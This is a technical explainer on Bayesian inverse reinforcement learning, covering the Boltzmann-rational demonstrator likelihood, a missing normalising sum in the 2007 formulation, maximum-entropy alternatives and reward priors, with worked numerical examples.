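# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: the demonstrator likelihood, reward priors and Markov chain Monte Carlo inference

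## Background: decision processes, inferring rewards from behaviour, and Bayes' rule

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. It assumes that the agent pursues some reward function, which assigns a numerical score to situations or actions, and produces a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the record. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in 2007 in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which combined a probabilistic model of the agent's choices with a prior distribution over rewards and a sampling algorithm. Most of the method's components are older. They include the theory of sequential decisions, the inverse problem that Stuart Russell posed in 1998, and a sampling rule that Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953.

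### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent making a sequence of choices in a partly random environment. A finite MDP has finite sets of states and actions, transition probabilities T(s,a,s′), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), and a reward function R(s,a), which gives the immediate payoff of taking a in s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend on the state alone, because observers usually have little information about the worth of individual actions and a larger table of rewards is easier to overfit. R(s,a) includes this case, with the same reward for every action in a state.

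A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A policy could consult the whole history, but in a finite MDP an agent loses nothing by looking only at the current state; the lecture notes in RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* set out the main argument, though they give only a hint for one key step: that for any policy and starting point some policy without memory makes the same discounted number of visits to every state-action pair. The value of a policy in state s is the total reward that the agent can expect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

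V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and actions from π.

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the value. For a fixed policy, the value is linear in the rewards because it is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times its expected discounted number of visits. Doubling every reward therefore doubles every value.

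Values obey a recursion. What a state is worth under π is the reward now plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent lands:

V^π(s) = R(s,π(s)) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,π(s),s′) V^π(s′).

This is the Bellman equation for a policy. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s, and the optimal action value Q*(s,a) is what the agent can expect if it takes a now, whether or not a is wise, and acts optimally from the next step on. The same recursion holds, with the best next action in place of the policy's action:

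Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′), and V*(s) = max_a Q*(s,a).

An agent that always takes an action with the highest Q* is optimal, so Q* summarises all the planning in one number per state and action. The gap between two actions' Q* values in a state is the expected return lost by choosing the worse one once and acting optimally afterwards.

Q* appears on both sides of its own equation, so one standard method for finding it starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below one per cent of its starting size after 44 rounds. This takes far less computation than comparing policies one by one, since 20 states with 4 actions each allow about a trillion deterministic policies. But it still requires computation over the whole MDP, which must be repeated, from scratch or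 from a nearby solution, whenever the reward changes.

### The stop-or-go example

The running example has one state and two actions. "Stop" gives a reward of 0, "Go" gives a reward of x, and either action ends the episode. An observer knows everything about this world except x.

The process ends after the first choice, so the discount factor has no effect and the Bellman equation reduces to Q*(stop) = 0 and Q*(go) = x. The optimal policy is to go if x is positive and stop if x is negative. If x = 0, both actions are optimal. The example attaches rewards to actions, whereas Ramachandran and Amir attach them to states. To match their convention, we would send the two actions to different end states and assign x to the one reached by going, which multiplies x by γ and changes nothing else.

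### The inverse problem and its many answers

Reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. Russell (1998) posed the IRL problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ramachandran and Amir restate it as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. In an MDP, the observer knows the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, sees some or all of the policy, and must infer the reward function R.

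Observed behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. If every state and action gives the same constant reward c and the process never ends, every policy has value c/(1 − γ) from every state. Every policy is then optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. If some policies end the task sooner than others, a positive constant favours the policies that take longer, and zero is the only constant guaranteed to make every policy optimal. In stop-or-go, x = 0 makes every policy optimal. Behaviour can also fail to distinguish between non-zero rewards, because a demonstrator who always goes is optimal for both x = 0.01 and x = 1,000.

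Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides, goes through the proof for rewards that depend on the state alone. A policy is optimal when its action has the highest action value in every state. The reward of the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is a condition on where the actions lead:

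Σ_s′ T(s,π(s),s′) V^π(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) V^π(s′) for every state s and action a.

Since V^π is linear in the rewards, these are linear inequalities in R. If two reward functions satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The solutions form a region of reward space that always includes the all-zero reward.

Ramachandran and Amir give a less degenerate example with four states. The optimal action in one state leads at random to three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the demonstrator keeps returning to try again. It could sensibly be trying to reach any one of the three, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

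Ng and Russell used a tie-breaker to choose among the rewards that fit. Their heuristics pick a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, and the resulting problem is a linear programme that a computer can solve quickly. Later methods use other tie-breakers, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) names maximum margin and maximum entropy as the most prominent. A tie-breaker yields one reward function but does not show how many others would have fitted equally well.

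The constant-reward example is more limited than people often assume because, as *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, it depends on a demonstrator who cares only about reward. In the maximum-entropy framework, a constant reward cannot explain every behaviour, because the agent also gains from keeping its choices random and would spread them out. Similarly, the Bayesian method's softmax model of the demonstrator implies random choice when all actions are worth the same, so a long run of "go" is evidence against x = 0.

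### Two aims: the reward itself, or a policy that performs well

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two goals of IRL. In reward learning, the goal is the reward function itself, which is useful for eliciting preferences in economics or modelling how a poker opponent values money or particular hands. In apprenticeship learning, the goal is a policy for the learner to use.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. In the stop-or-go example, the learner needs only the sign of x to act well, but it also needs the size of x to learn the reward.

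Someone who wants only a policy could skip the reward and copy the actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides learning from demonstrations into replicating the behaviour directly (behavioural cloning) and learning its hidden objective. Cloning takes less computation, but the clone learns from the states that the expert visited and may do badly once its own mistakes lead it to other states. The argument for learning the reward is that it still applies when the environment changes. If the reward for stopping rises from 0 to 0.5, a clone that learned "go" still goes, while a learner that has inferred x = 0.3 stops. Knowing only the sign of x is no longer enough to choose the right action, so finding a good policy and recovering the reward are closer aims in a changing environment than in a fixed one.

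### Bayes' rule over reward functions

The Bayesian approach keeps every reward function in play and gives each a weight. Write D for the demonstrations, a list of state-action pairs. Bayes' rule is

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

P(R) is the reward prior, the distribution over reward functions that the analyst holds before seeing any behaviour. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a demonstrator with reward R would make the observed choices D. Their product, divided by P(D), is the reward posterior P(R | D).

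We can work out the stop-or-go example by hand. Let the prior on x be uniform between −1 and 1, with density 1/2, and suppose that the demonstrator never errs and chooses "go" once. The likelihood of that choice is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, so P(D) is 1/2 and the posterior is uniform between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2. Further "go" choices leave the posterior unchanged. If the demonstrator also chooses "stop" even once, P(D) is zero and the posterior is undefined, because a perfect optimiser would make both choices only if x = 0, and a continuous prior gives that point probability zero. Much of what follows depends on replacing the perfect optimiser with a model that allows for mistakes.

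In larger problems the obstacle is the denominator,

P(D) = ∫ P(D | R) P(R) dR,

the average likelihood over all reward functions that the prior allows. With 20 states and one unknown reward per state, the integral runs over 20 dimensions. A grid with ten values per dimension has 10²⁰ points, and at each of them the analyst must solve the decision problem for Q* before evaluating the likelihood. Algebra offers no general way round this, since the maximum in the Bellman equation puts a kink in Q* wherever the optimal policy changes. Ramachandran and Amir found even the mean of the posterior hard to derive analytically under the simplest prior, the uniform one.

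Comparing two reward functions is much easier:

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(D | R₁) P(R₁) / [ P(D | R₂) P(R₂) ].

P(D) is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The transition probabilities also cancel, as Bajgar and colleagues note, because they do not depend on the demonstrator's reward function R. Terms that vary with R have to stay, including the softmax likelihood's normalising sum over the actions in each state.

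### Sampling with ratios alone

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior using only ratios of posterior probabilities. It is a random walk through reward space that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. With enough samples, one can estimate the posterior's mean, spread and other properties.

The simplest version is the Metropolis rule. From the current reward function R, the sampler proposes a random move to a nearby R̃, where proposing R̃ from R is as likely as proposing R from R̃. It accepts the move with probability min{1, P(R̃ | D)/P(R | D)}, so it always moves if the posterior density at R̃ is at least as high as at R. If it rejects the move, it stays at R and counts R again as a sample.

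An example with two reward functions, whose unnormalised densities are 6 and 2, shows why this gives the right frequencies. Suppose the walk always proposes moving to the other function. It always accepts a move from the second to the first, and accepts the reverse move one time in three. In the long run, moves in the two directions are equally frequent, so the walk visits the first function three times as often as the second, matching the ratio of 6 to 2. The acceptance rule uses only this ratio, so the sum of the densities isn't needed. The same balance holds between every pair of points in a larger space.

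The guarantee applies only in the long run, which can take many steps to reach. Bajgar and colleagues observe that when a walk makes large jumps, most proposals land in improbable places and are rejected, while small jumps produce very similar samples. Bayesian IRL also requires computing a new set of Q* values for each proposal, accepted or not.

### What the 2007 paper added

Ramachandran and Amir combined these ideas and claimed several advantages over earlier work. Their method returns a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, and the spread of that distribution reflects the ambiguity of the inverse problem. It allows for a fallible demonstrator, whereas Ng and Russell's formulation assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. It also needs only a set of recorded state-action pairs, not a full policy, although the third of Ng and Russell's algorithms already worked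 from a finite set of observed trajectories. The new method differed in how it treated gaps in the data, where the posterior stays wide and depends mainly on the prior. The prior can also include outside knowledge, the method can combine evidence from several demonstrators, and the paper supplied a sampler, PolicyWalk, to carry out the inference. The method assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its reward, not exploring, and that its policy stays the same over time. A novice who improves halfway through the recording violates the assumption of a fixed policy, and the model would give the early mistakes and the later skilled actions equal weight as evidence of what the novice wants.

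## The Boltzmann-rational likelihood

The likelihood P(D | R) links rewards to behaviour in Bayes' rule. To build theirs, Ramachandran and Amir assume only that the demonstrator tries to maximise its reward and that its policy is stationary. They don't specify how it arrived at that policy, which it may have learned by reinforcement learning in the same environment.

### From the assumptions to a formula

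Because the policy is stationary, each choice depends only on the reward function and on the state in which the demonstrator makes it. Once we fix R, one choice gives no information about another, and the probability of a record of k choices is a product:

P(D | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R).

The method has the practical advantage of learning from partial demonstrations, and even from scattered state-action pairs that do not form a continuous trajectory (Brown and Niekum, 2017, *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

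Each factor needs a formula that, unlike the perfect optimiser, allows for mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir require that the higher Q*(s,a) is, the more likely the demonstrator is to choose a, and that this tendency is stronger the more confident the observer is in the demonstrator's skill. Many formulas have these properties. They chose an exponential, which they describe as "easy to reason with":

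P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b)).

This is the softmax, or Boltzmann, distribution. The second name comes from physics, where the same formula gives how often a system at a given temperature occupies each of its energy levels. The rationality coefficient β acts as an inverse temperature. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows its choices concentrate on the best action. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β × the gap between their Q* values), so at β = 2 the demonstrator chooses an action whose Q* value is 0.5 lower about 37% as often as the better one.

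In stop-or-go, where Q*(stop) = 0 and Q*(go) = x, the formula reduces to P(go) = 1/(1 + exp(−βx)). With β = 2, the demonstrator goes with probability 0.88 if x = 1, 0.50 if x = 0 and 0.12 if x = −1. The likelihoods of three "go" choices in a row are 0.68, 0.125 and 0.0017 for these values of x. Under the uniform prior on x between −1 and 1, the three choices reduce the probability that x is negative from 50% to about 8%. If we assumed the demonstrator was a perfect optimiser, the first "go" would reduce it to zero. The Boltzmann likelihood draws weaker conclusions from each choice, but it still gives a usable posterior when choices conflict. If the demonstrator then stops once, the likelihood ratio for x = 1 over x = 0 falls from 5.5 to 1.3.

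Because the formula uses Q*, the model describes a demonstrator who may err now but values each action as if it will never err again. Suppose the demonstrator can either take a sure payment of 0.95 or open a door that leads to a stop-or-go choice with x = 1 (ignoring discounting). Q* for the door is 1, because the best later choice is to go, and with β = 2 the demonstrator opens the door 52% of the time. But once through the door, it will wrongly stop 12% of the time, so opening the door is worth only 0.88 on average.

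*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes an alternative, the self-consistent Boltzmann policy, which computes each action's value on the assumption that the demonstrator will keep making errors. A self-consistent demonstrator opens the door 47% of the time. The policy's weakness is that its equations can have more than one solution, whereas Q* is unique for every reward function. Cundy and Filan noticed no practical problems from the multiple solutions.

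### The missing sum

Ramachandran and Amir write each factor as exp(β Q*)/Z_i, without writing out the sum in the denominator. They then multiply the factors into one exponential of the summed Q* values, divided by "the appropriate normalizing constant" Z. When they apply Bayes' rule in their equation (3), a single constant Z′ replaces both Z and P(D). They remark that Z′ is hard to compute, but that this doesn't matter because the sampler needs only ratios of posterior densities.

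Taking ratios removes P(D) but not Z, because Z depends on R. Z is a product of sums over actions, with one sum for each recorded choice. The proof of Theorem 4, the paper's result on how fast PolicyWalk converges, also drops Z.

Read literally, equation (3) weights each reward function by its prior times exp(β Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i)). Consider what happens if we add a constant c to the reward of every state in a process that never ends. Every Q* value rises by c/(1 − γ). In the softmax, the factor exp(βc/(1 − γ)) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels, as it should, because the constant changes nothing about how the demonstrator behaves. Without the denominator nothing cancels, and k observations multiply the weight by

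exp(βkc/(1 − γ)).

With β = 1, k = 10, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the exponent is 10, so two reward functions that predict identical behaviour would differ in posterior weight by a factor of about 22,000.

The distortion is always towards higher rewards, because raising the reward of any state never lowers any Q* value. Under a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax, the unnormalised weight is therefore greatest when every state has reward Rmax, whatever the demonstrator did.

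In the stop-or-go example, the formula loses the evidence from a "stop". Because Q*(stop) = 0, each "stop" multiplies the unnormalised weight by exp(0) = 1 and leaves it unchanged. The table gives the weights for β = 2.

| | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three "go", softmax | 0.0017 | 0.125 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Three "go", sum left out | 0.0025 | 1 | 403 | 162,755 |
| Three "go" and three "stop", softmax | 0.0012 | 0.0156 | 0.0012 | 0.000006 |
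| Three "go" and three "stop", sum left out | 0.0025 | 1 | 403 | 162,755 |

A demonstrator who stops as often as it goes is most probably indifferent, and the softmax likelihood peaks at x = 0. Without the sum in the denominator, the estimate would be as high as the prior allows. The denominator accounts for the actions the demonstrator rejected. A reward function that makes them attractive has a large denominator and so a low likelihood.

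Fixing the formula takes almost no extra computation, because PolicyWalk already computes the value of every action for each reward vector it proposes. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include the sum over actions, as do Brown and Niekum, and Bajgar and colleagues. The softmax with its sum is now the usual form. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce it as the way researchers typically model the human.

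### Why an exponential

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of all available options. Under this rule, the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The softmax is Luce's rule with exp(βQ*) as the weight. The exponential follows if we also require the ratio to depend only on the difference between the two options' values. Let g(d) be the ratio for a difference of d. If three actions are separated by successive differences of u and v, the probability ratios multiply, so g(u + v) = g(u)g(v), and the only continuous positive functions that satisfy this are exponentials.

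Economists derive the same formula from random-utility models, which Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s made a standard tool for studying choices such as how to travel to work. In these models, the agent always takes the option that looks best but perceives each option's value with an error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail) of scale 1/β, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax. In stop-or-go, the agent goes when x plus the difference between the two errors is positive. That difference follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of going is again 1/(1 + exp(−βx)).

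Cundy and Filan cite a third justification, due to Ortega and Braun, in which the agent starts out indifferent between its actions and must spend effort to find out which are better. If the effort, in units of reward, is 1/β times the relative entropy of the final choice probabilities with respect to the uniform distribution, the softmax maximizes expected reward minus effort. With x = 1 and β = 2, going 88% of the time earns 0.88 and takes 0.16 of effort, for a net gain of 0.72. Going every time earns 1 but takes 0.35 of effort, for a net gain of 0.65. On this account, the demonstrator makes errors because avoiding them would take more effort than it is worth, and a low β means that finding the better action takes more effort.

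Cognitive scientists call the idea inverse planning: people infer each other's goals by inverting a model of rational planning. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2006) inverted a model of approximately rational agents a year before Ramachandran and Amir's paper. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses the softmax explicitly, with β as a measure of how deterministic the agent's actions are.

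### Counting actions and counting paths

The assumption of independent errors distorts predictions and inferences when two actions are really the same. Suppose the demonstrator has two identical "go" buttons. Each gets its own error, so going has two chances of looking better than it is. At x = 0, the second button raises the softmax probability of going from 1/2 to 2/3, though the world and the demonstrator's preferences are unchanged. It also changes the inferred preference. With β = 2, a demonstrator who goes half the time appears indifferent if the analyst's model has one button, but appears to dislike going (x = −0.35) if the model has two.

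Economists have known of this objection since 1960, when Gérard Debreu raised it against Luce's rule. The Boltzmann model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, although Cundy and Filan write that it violates the principle. The difficulty is that people choosing among near-copies do violate it. In the taxi world that Cundy and Filan use, a driver in a corner of the grid has two moves that run into a wall, and both leave the taxi where it is with the same penalty. The softmax counts them separately, which doubles the odds of wasting a turn.

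Exact duplicate actions are easy to handle because the analyst can merge them before computing the likelihood. Baker and colleagues avoid the corner problem by removing blocked moves from the agent's options. Near-duplicates, such as two routes that differ by one street, are harder because it is not obvious how similar two actions must be to count as one.

The softmax over Q* also differs from its main rival in how it assigns probabilities to routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Among all the distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrator's average features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, it picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further preferences. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential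 of its total reward. The model has no separate β because scaling the reward has the same effect.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B. Path 3 separates from the others at the start, while paths 1 and 2 share a first stretch and then divide. The trajectory model gives each path a probability of one third. Under the softmax over Q*, the demonstrator takes each branch half the time at both forks, so path 3 gets 50% and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. They call this label bias, a term from the literature on sequence models. The softmax divides probability separately at each fork, so paths with fewer forks get more. The same three paths would also have different probabilities on the return trip under the softmax.

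The two models can imply different rewards for the same data. Suppose β = 1 and drivers take path 3 half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The paths are then equally good under the softmax over Q*, but path 3 is better than the others by ln 2, about 0.69, under the trajectory model. If drivers instead use the three paths equally often, the paths are equally good under the trajectory model, but paths 1 and 2 are better than path 3 by ln 2 under the softmax over Q*.

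We can also write the trajectory model as a softmax at each step, with different values inside it. The algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues give adds up, at each state, the exponentiated rewards of every path onwards. Taking logarithms turns this sum into a Bellman equation in which a smooth maximum replaces the ordinary one:

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q_soft(s,a)).

These are soft-optimal values. The smooth maximum is never below the ordinary maximum and grows with the number of good options, so a soft-optimal agent gains from having options even when it would never want some of them. In the three-path example at β = 1, the branch that leads to two paths is worth 0.69 more than the single path, so drivers take it two-thirds of the time. In the door example at β = 2, the choice behind the door has a soft value of 1.06, compared with 1 under Q* and 0.88 for a self-consistent demonstrator.

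If paths 1 and 2 go round opposite sides of a small park, drivers probably think of them as one route, and 50/25/25 is the better prediction. If the paths have little in common, one third each is more natural. The trajectory model therefore extends the duplicated-button problem over time, since every extra path adds probability whether or not it is a real alternative.

Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, predicting the routes of 7,403 trips held out from training. The trajectory model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3% for the softmax over Q*. The predicted route matched at least nine tenths of the actual one in 53.0% of trips for the trajectory model, against 50.4% for the softmax. These differences are statistically significant but small. The trajectory model also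 gave the drivers' paths a higher average log probability, −6.85 against −7.91, though part of this gap may come from training it on a restricted class of reasonably good paths, which leaves more probability for each.

When transitions are random, the tractable version of the 2008 model also overvalues gambles, because it multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the transitions along it. An even chance of a reward of 2 or 0 gets a value of log(½e² + ½), or about 1.43, though its expected reward is 1. Maximum causal entropy IRL corrects this by averaging the soft values over the possible next states. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL. Bayesian IRL can use it too, by replacing Q* in the likelihood with the soft-optimal values.

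### Mistakes that repeat

All these models assume the demonstrator is equally reliable throughout, but real records often contain a few gross errors among many good choices. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, give the example of taxi data in which most drivers are competent and honest but a few are new to the job or take detours to raise the fare. They keep the softmax over Q* but give every recorded action its own β between 0 and 1, with a prior that places most of these values near 1 and allows a few near 0. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating each action's reliability.

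In a simplified version for stop-or-go, suppose each choice has β = 1 with probability 0.95 and β = 0 with probability 0.05. If x = 6, an ordinary softmax with β = 1 gives a single "stop" a probability of 0.0025, and the mixture gives it 0.027. If x = 12, the softmax probability falls to 0.000006 but the mixture probability is still 0.025, so one bizarre action can no longer outweigh a long record of sensible ones. The mixture makes no difference in the three-path example, because actions of equal value get equal probability at any β. Zheng and colleagues report more accurate rewards than earlier methods on synthetic data and on real vehicle routes, though they produce a single estimate of the reward, not a posterior.

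Separate β values help when errors are rare and unrelated, but not when a demonstrator with a bad habit makes the same error every time. Suppose that x is really 1 but the demonstrator stops ten times out of habit. With β = 2, each "stop" is e² (about 7.4) times more likely if x = −1 than if x = 1. Because the likelihood multiplies the choices as if they were independent, ten of them favour the wrong reward by a factor of about 485 million. More data of this kind makes the posterior more confident in the wrong reward. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) similarly criticizes the cognitive-science models, most of which treat every mistake as noise in the choice of action and so cannot represent mistaken goals or plans.

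Cundy and Filan study one such pattern, in which people plan in chunks. Someone crossing a city might choose between walking and taking a taxi, and may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if it would be fastest. An observer who assumes that they weighed every option could conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis. In the simulated taxi world, the driver has ready-made routes to certain places and uses them even when they are not quite the best. Standard Bayesian IRL failed to recover the driver's reward function, while a version that allowed for planning in chunks remained accurate. The same change greatly improved predictions of the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players move between Wikipedia articles by following links.

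Brown and Niekum cite several studies in which the softmax modelled human behaviour well, among them the 2009 work of Baker and colleagues. In that study, sixteen participants watched animations of a small circle moving through a maze along paths the experimenters had designed, and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. The results are evidence about how people interpret actions, and Baker and colleagues leave open how closely this matches the way people choose actions.

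The results are also evidence against relying on random noise alone. One of their models gave the agent a single fixed goal, so only noise could explain a detour, while another allowed the goal to change. In the first experiment, the changing-goal model fitted people's ratings significantly better. It also explained the paths far better, with a log marginal likelihood of −641.9 against −773.6 for the fixed-goal model, which did barely better than a simple rule based only on the latest move (−778.5). Both planning models use the same softmax, so the improvement came from a richer account of what the agent might want.

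Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two simulated demonstrators that departed more mildly from the softmax policy. One was a reinforcement learner that they stopped before it had fully learned the task, and the other maximised its reward over only the next few steps, slightly fewer than the task required. Their method recovered substantially better rewards and policies from both than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This suggests that the softmax likelihood still works when demonstrators are nearly optimal in some other way, but planning slightly too few steps ahead is a much smaller error than a fixed habit.

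The most constructive reply to the objection about systematic error is to replace the softmax over Q*, since any model that assigns probabilities to actions given a reward function can serve as the likelihood. Cundy and Filan's version keeps Bayes' rule, a sampler based on PolicyWalk and the softmax, but applies the softmax to chunks of behaviour as well as to single actions. The observer sees only the actions and must consider every sequence of chunks that could have produced them, and the number of such sequences grows exponentially with the number of possible destinations.

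## Priors over reward functions

The reward posterior combines the likelihood with the reward prior P(R). More data weakens the prior's influence only where the candidate reward functions predict different behaviour. In stop-or-go with β = 2, each "go" is 7.4 times as likely under x = 1 as under x = −1, so four in a row outweigh a prior that favours x = −1 by 1,000 to 1. But x = 5 and x = 50 both predict "go" almost every time, and their likelihoods still differ by less than 5% after a thousand "go" choices, so the choice between those two values depends almost entirely on the prior.

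When two reward functions predict different choices and β is high, a few demonstrations are enough to outweigh the prior. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that at large β the likelihood ratio between two reward functions becomes so extreme that the prior ratio has little effect. It therefore raises the likelihood ratio, but not the prior ratio, to the power 1/T in the sampler's acceptance step. With T = 10, ten recorded choices count as much as one would without this change.

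Ramachandran and Amir argue from the principle of maximum entropy that, without other information, we may treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution. The prior is then a product with one factor per state. Bajgar and colleagues define the prior more generally as a stochastic process, which gives a joint distribution over the rewards of any set of state-action pairs, so rewards can be correlated.

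A proper prior (one with total probability 1) always gives a proper posterior under the softmax likelihood. The likelihood of a finite set of demonstrations is positive and at most 1 for every reward function, so its average over the prior, P(D), is positive and finite.

### Flat priors, with and without bounds

For an observer who is "completely agnostic", Ramachandran and Amir suggest the uniform prior:

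P(R) = 1/(2Rmax)^N if −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax for all N states, and 0 otherwise.

Inside these bounds the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, and outside them it is zero whatever the evidence. The uniform prior is still informative. With 100 states, on average ten will have rewards in the top tenth of the range, so valuable states are common under this prior. It also favours small differences between rewards over large ones, and behaviour depends on these differences. If two states have independent rewards, each uniform between −1 and 1, the difference between them has a triangular distribution that peaks at zero. Its size exceeds 1 with probability 1/4, compared with 1/2 if the difference were uniform over the same range.

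A prior that suits one environment can also be biased in another. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves this for priors that it defines relative to a particular environment. Its counterexample uses two environments that differ only in their discount factor. In the second, the set of rewards that make one policy optimal has a different volume from the set that makes the other policy optimal.

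If we don't want to choose Rmax, Ramachandran and Amir propose the improper prior P(R) = 1 for all reward vectors. Its total mass is infinite, which is sometimes harmless in Bayesian statistics because the data can still make the posterior finite. In this model they can't. Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the softmax likelihood unchanged in a process that never ends. Write each reward function as R₀ + c, where R₀ gives the first state a reward of zero. Then

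P(D) = ∫ P(D | R₀) dR₀ × ∫ dc,

and the second integral is infinite whatever the demonstrator did.

Fixing one state's reward at zero removes this problem but leaves another. In stop-or-go, where the reward for stopping is already zero, a flat prior on x and a record of m "go" and n "stop" choices give

P(D) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ p^(m−1) (1−p)^(n−1) dp.

Under a flat prior, the integral of the likelihood over x is finite only if the record contains at least one "go" and one "stop". After one of each it is 1/β, but after any number of "go" choices alone it is infinite, because the likelihood approaches 1 as x grows. In larger problems, the integral is also infinite whenever some reward function makes every recorded action strictly the best. The posterior is therefore improper whenever the demonstrator is flawless and has a single best action in every recorded state.

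A Metropolis sampler runs without error even when the posterior is improper, because it needs only density ratios, which remain finite. The output looks like that of any other run, but the chain has no distribution to converge to, and a longer run will give a different average.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, think PolicyWalk did poorly in their tests because of its "very restrictive prior". On random decision processes and random mazes, their own sampler produced better policies than the demonstrator's, while PolicyWalk on average did not. But their reward prior was a product of Beta(1,1) distributions, which are uniform between 0 and 1, so the shape of the reward prior is unlikely to explain the gap. Their sampler also differs by putting a prior on β. And the acceptance rule they give for PolicyWalk uses exp(β Σ Q*) without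 the softmax sum, and this omission favours high rewards everywhere. Their experiments don't separate these explanations, and the missing sum is at least as plausible a cause as the prior.

### Gaussian and Laplacian priors

Many real problems have "parsimonious reward structures", as Ramachandran and Amir put it, with negligible rewards in most states. For these they suggest one of two priors centred on zero:

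Gaussian: P(R(s) = r) = (1/(√(2π) σ)) exp(−r²/2σ²)

Laplacian: P(R(s) = r) = (1/2σ) exp(−|r|/2σ).

The printed Laplacian density integrates to 2 instead of 1. With scale b, it should be (1/(2b)) exp(−|r|/b). The extra factor of 2 cancels from every ratio of densities, so the error does not affect a sampler.

A Laplacian prior fits the belief that many rewards are near zero and a few are large better than a Gaussian prior does. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the Laplacian puts 13% of its mass within 0.1 of zero, compared with 8% for the Gaussian. It also puts more mass beyond ±3, 1.4% compared with 0.27%.

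The two priors also favour different constant shifts of the same reward. Suppose rewards of (0, 0, 1) in three states fit the data, and adding any constant to all three fits equally well. Among these rewards, the Gaussian density is highest at (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), where the mean is zero, and the Laplacian density is highest at (0, 0, 1), where the median is zero. Only the MAP reward is sparse, because the Laplacian posterior is continuous and a draw from it has zero probability of containing a reward of exactly 0.

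Under the Gaussian prior, the observer's belief about the average reward remains a normal distribution with variance σ²/N, however many demonstrations there are. This is because the likelihood depends only on the rewards' deviations from their average, and the average of independent Gaussian draws is independent of those deviations.

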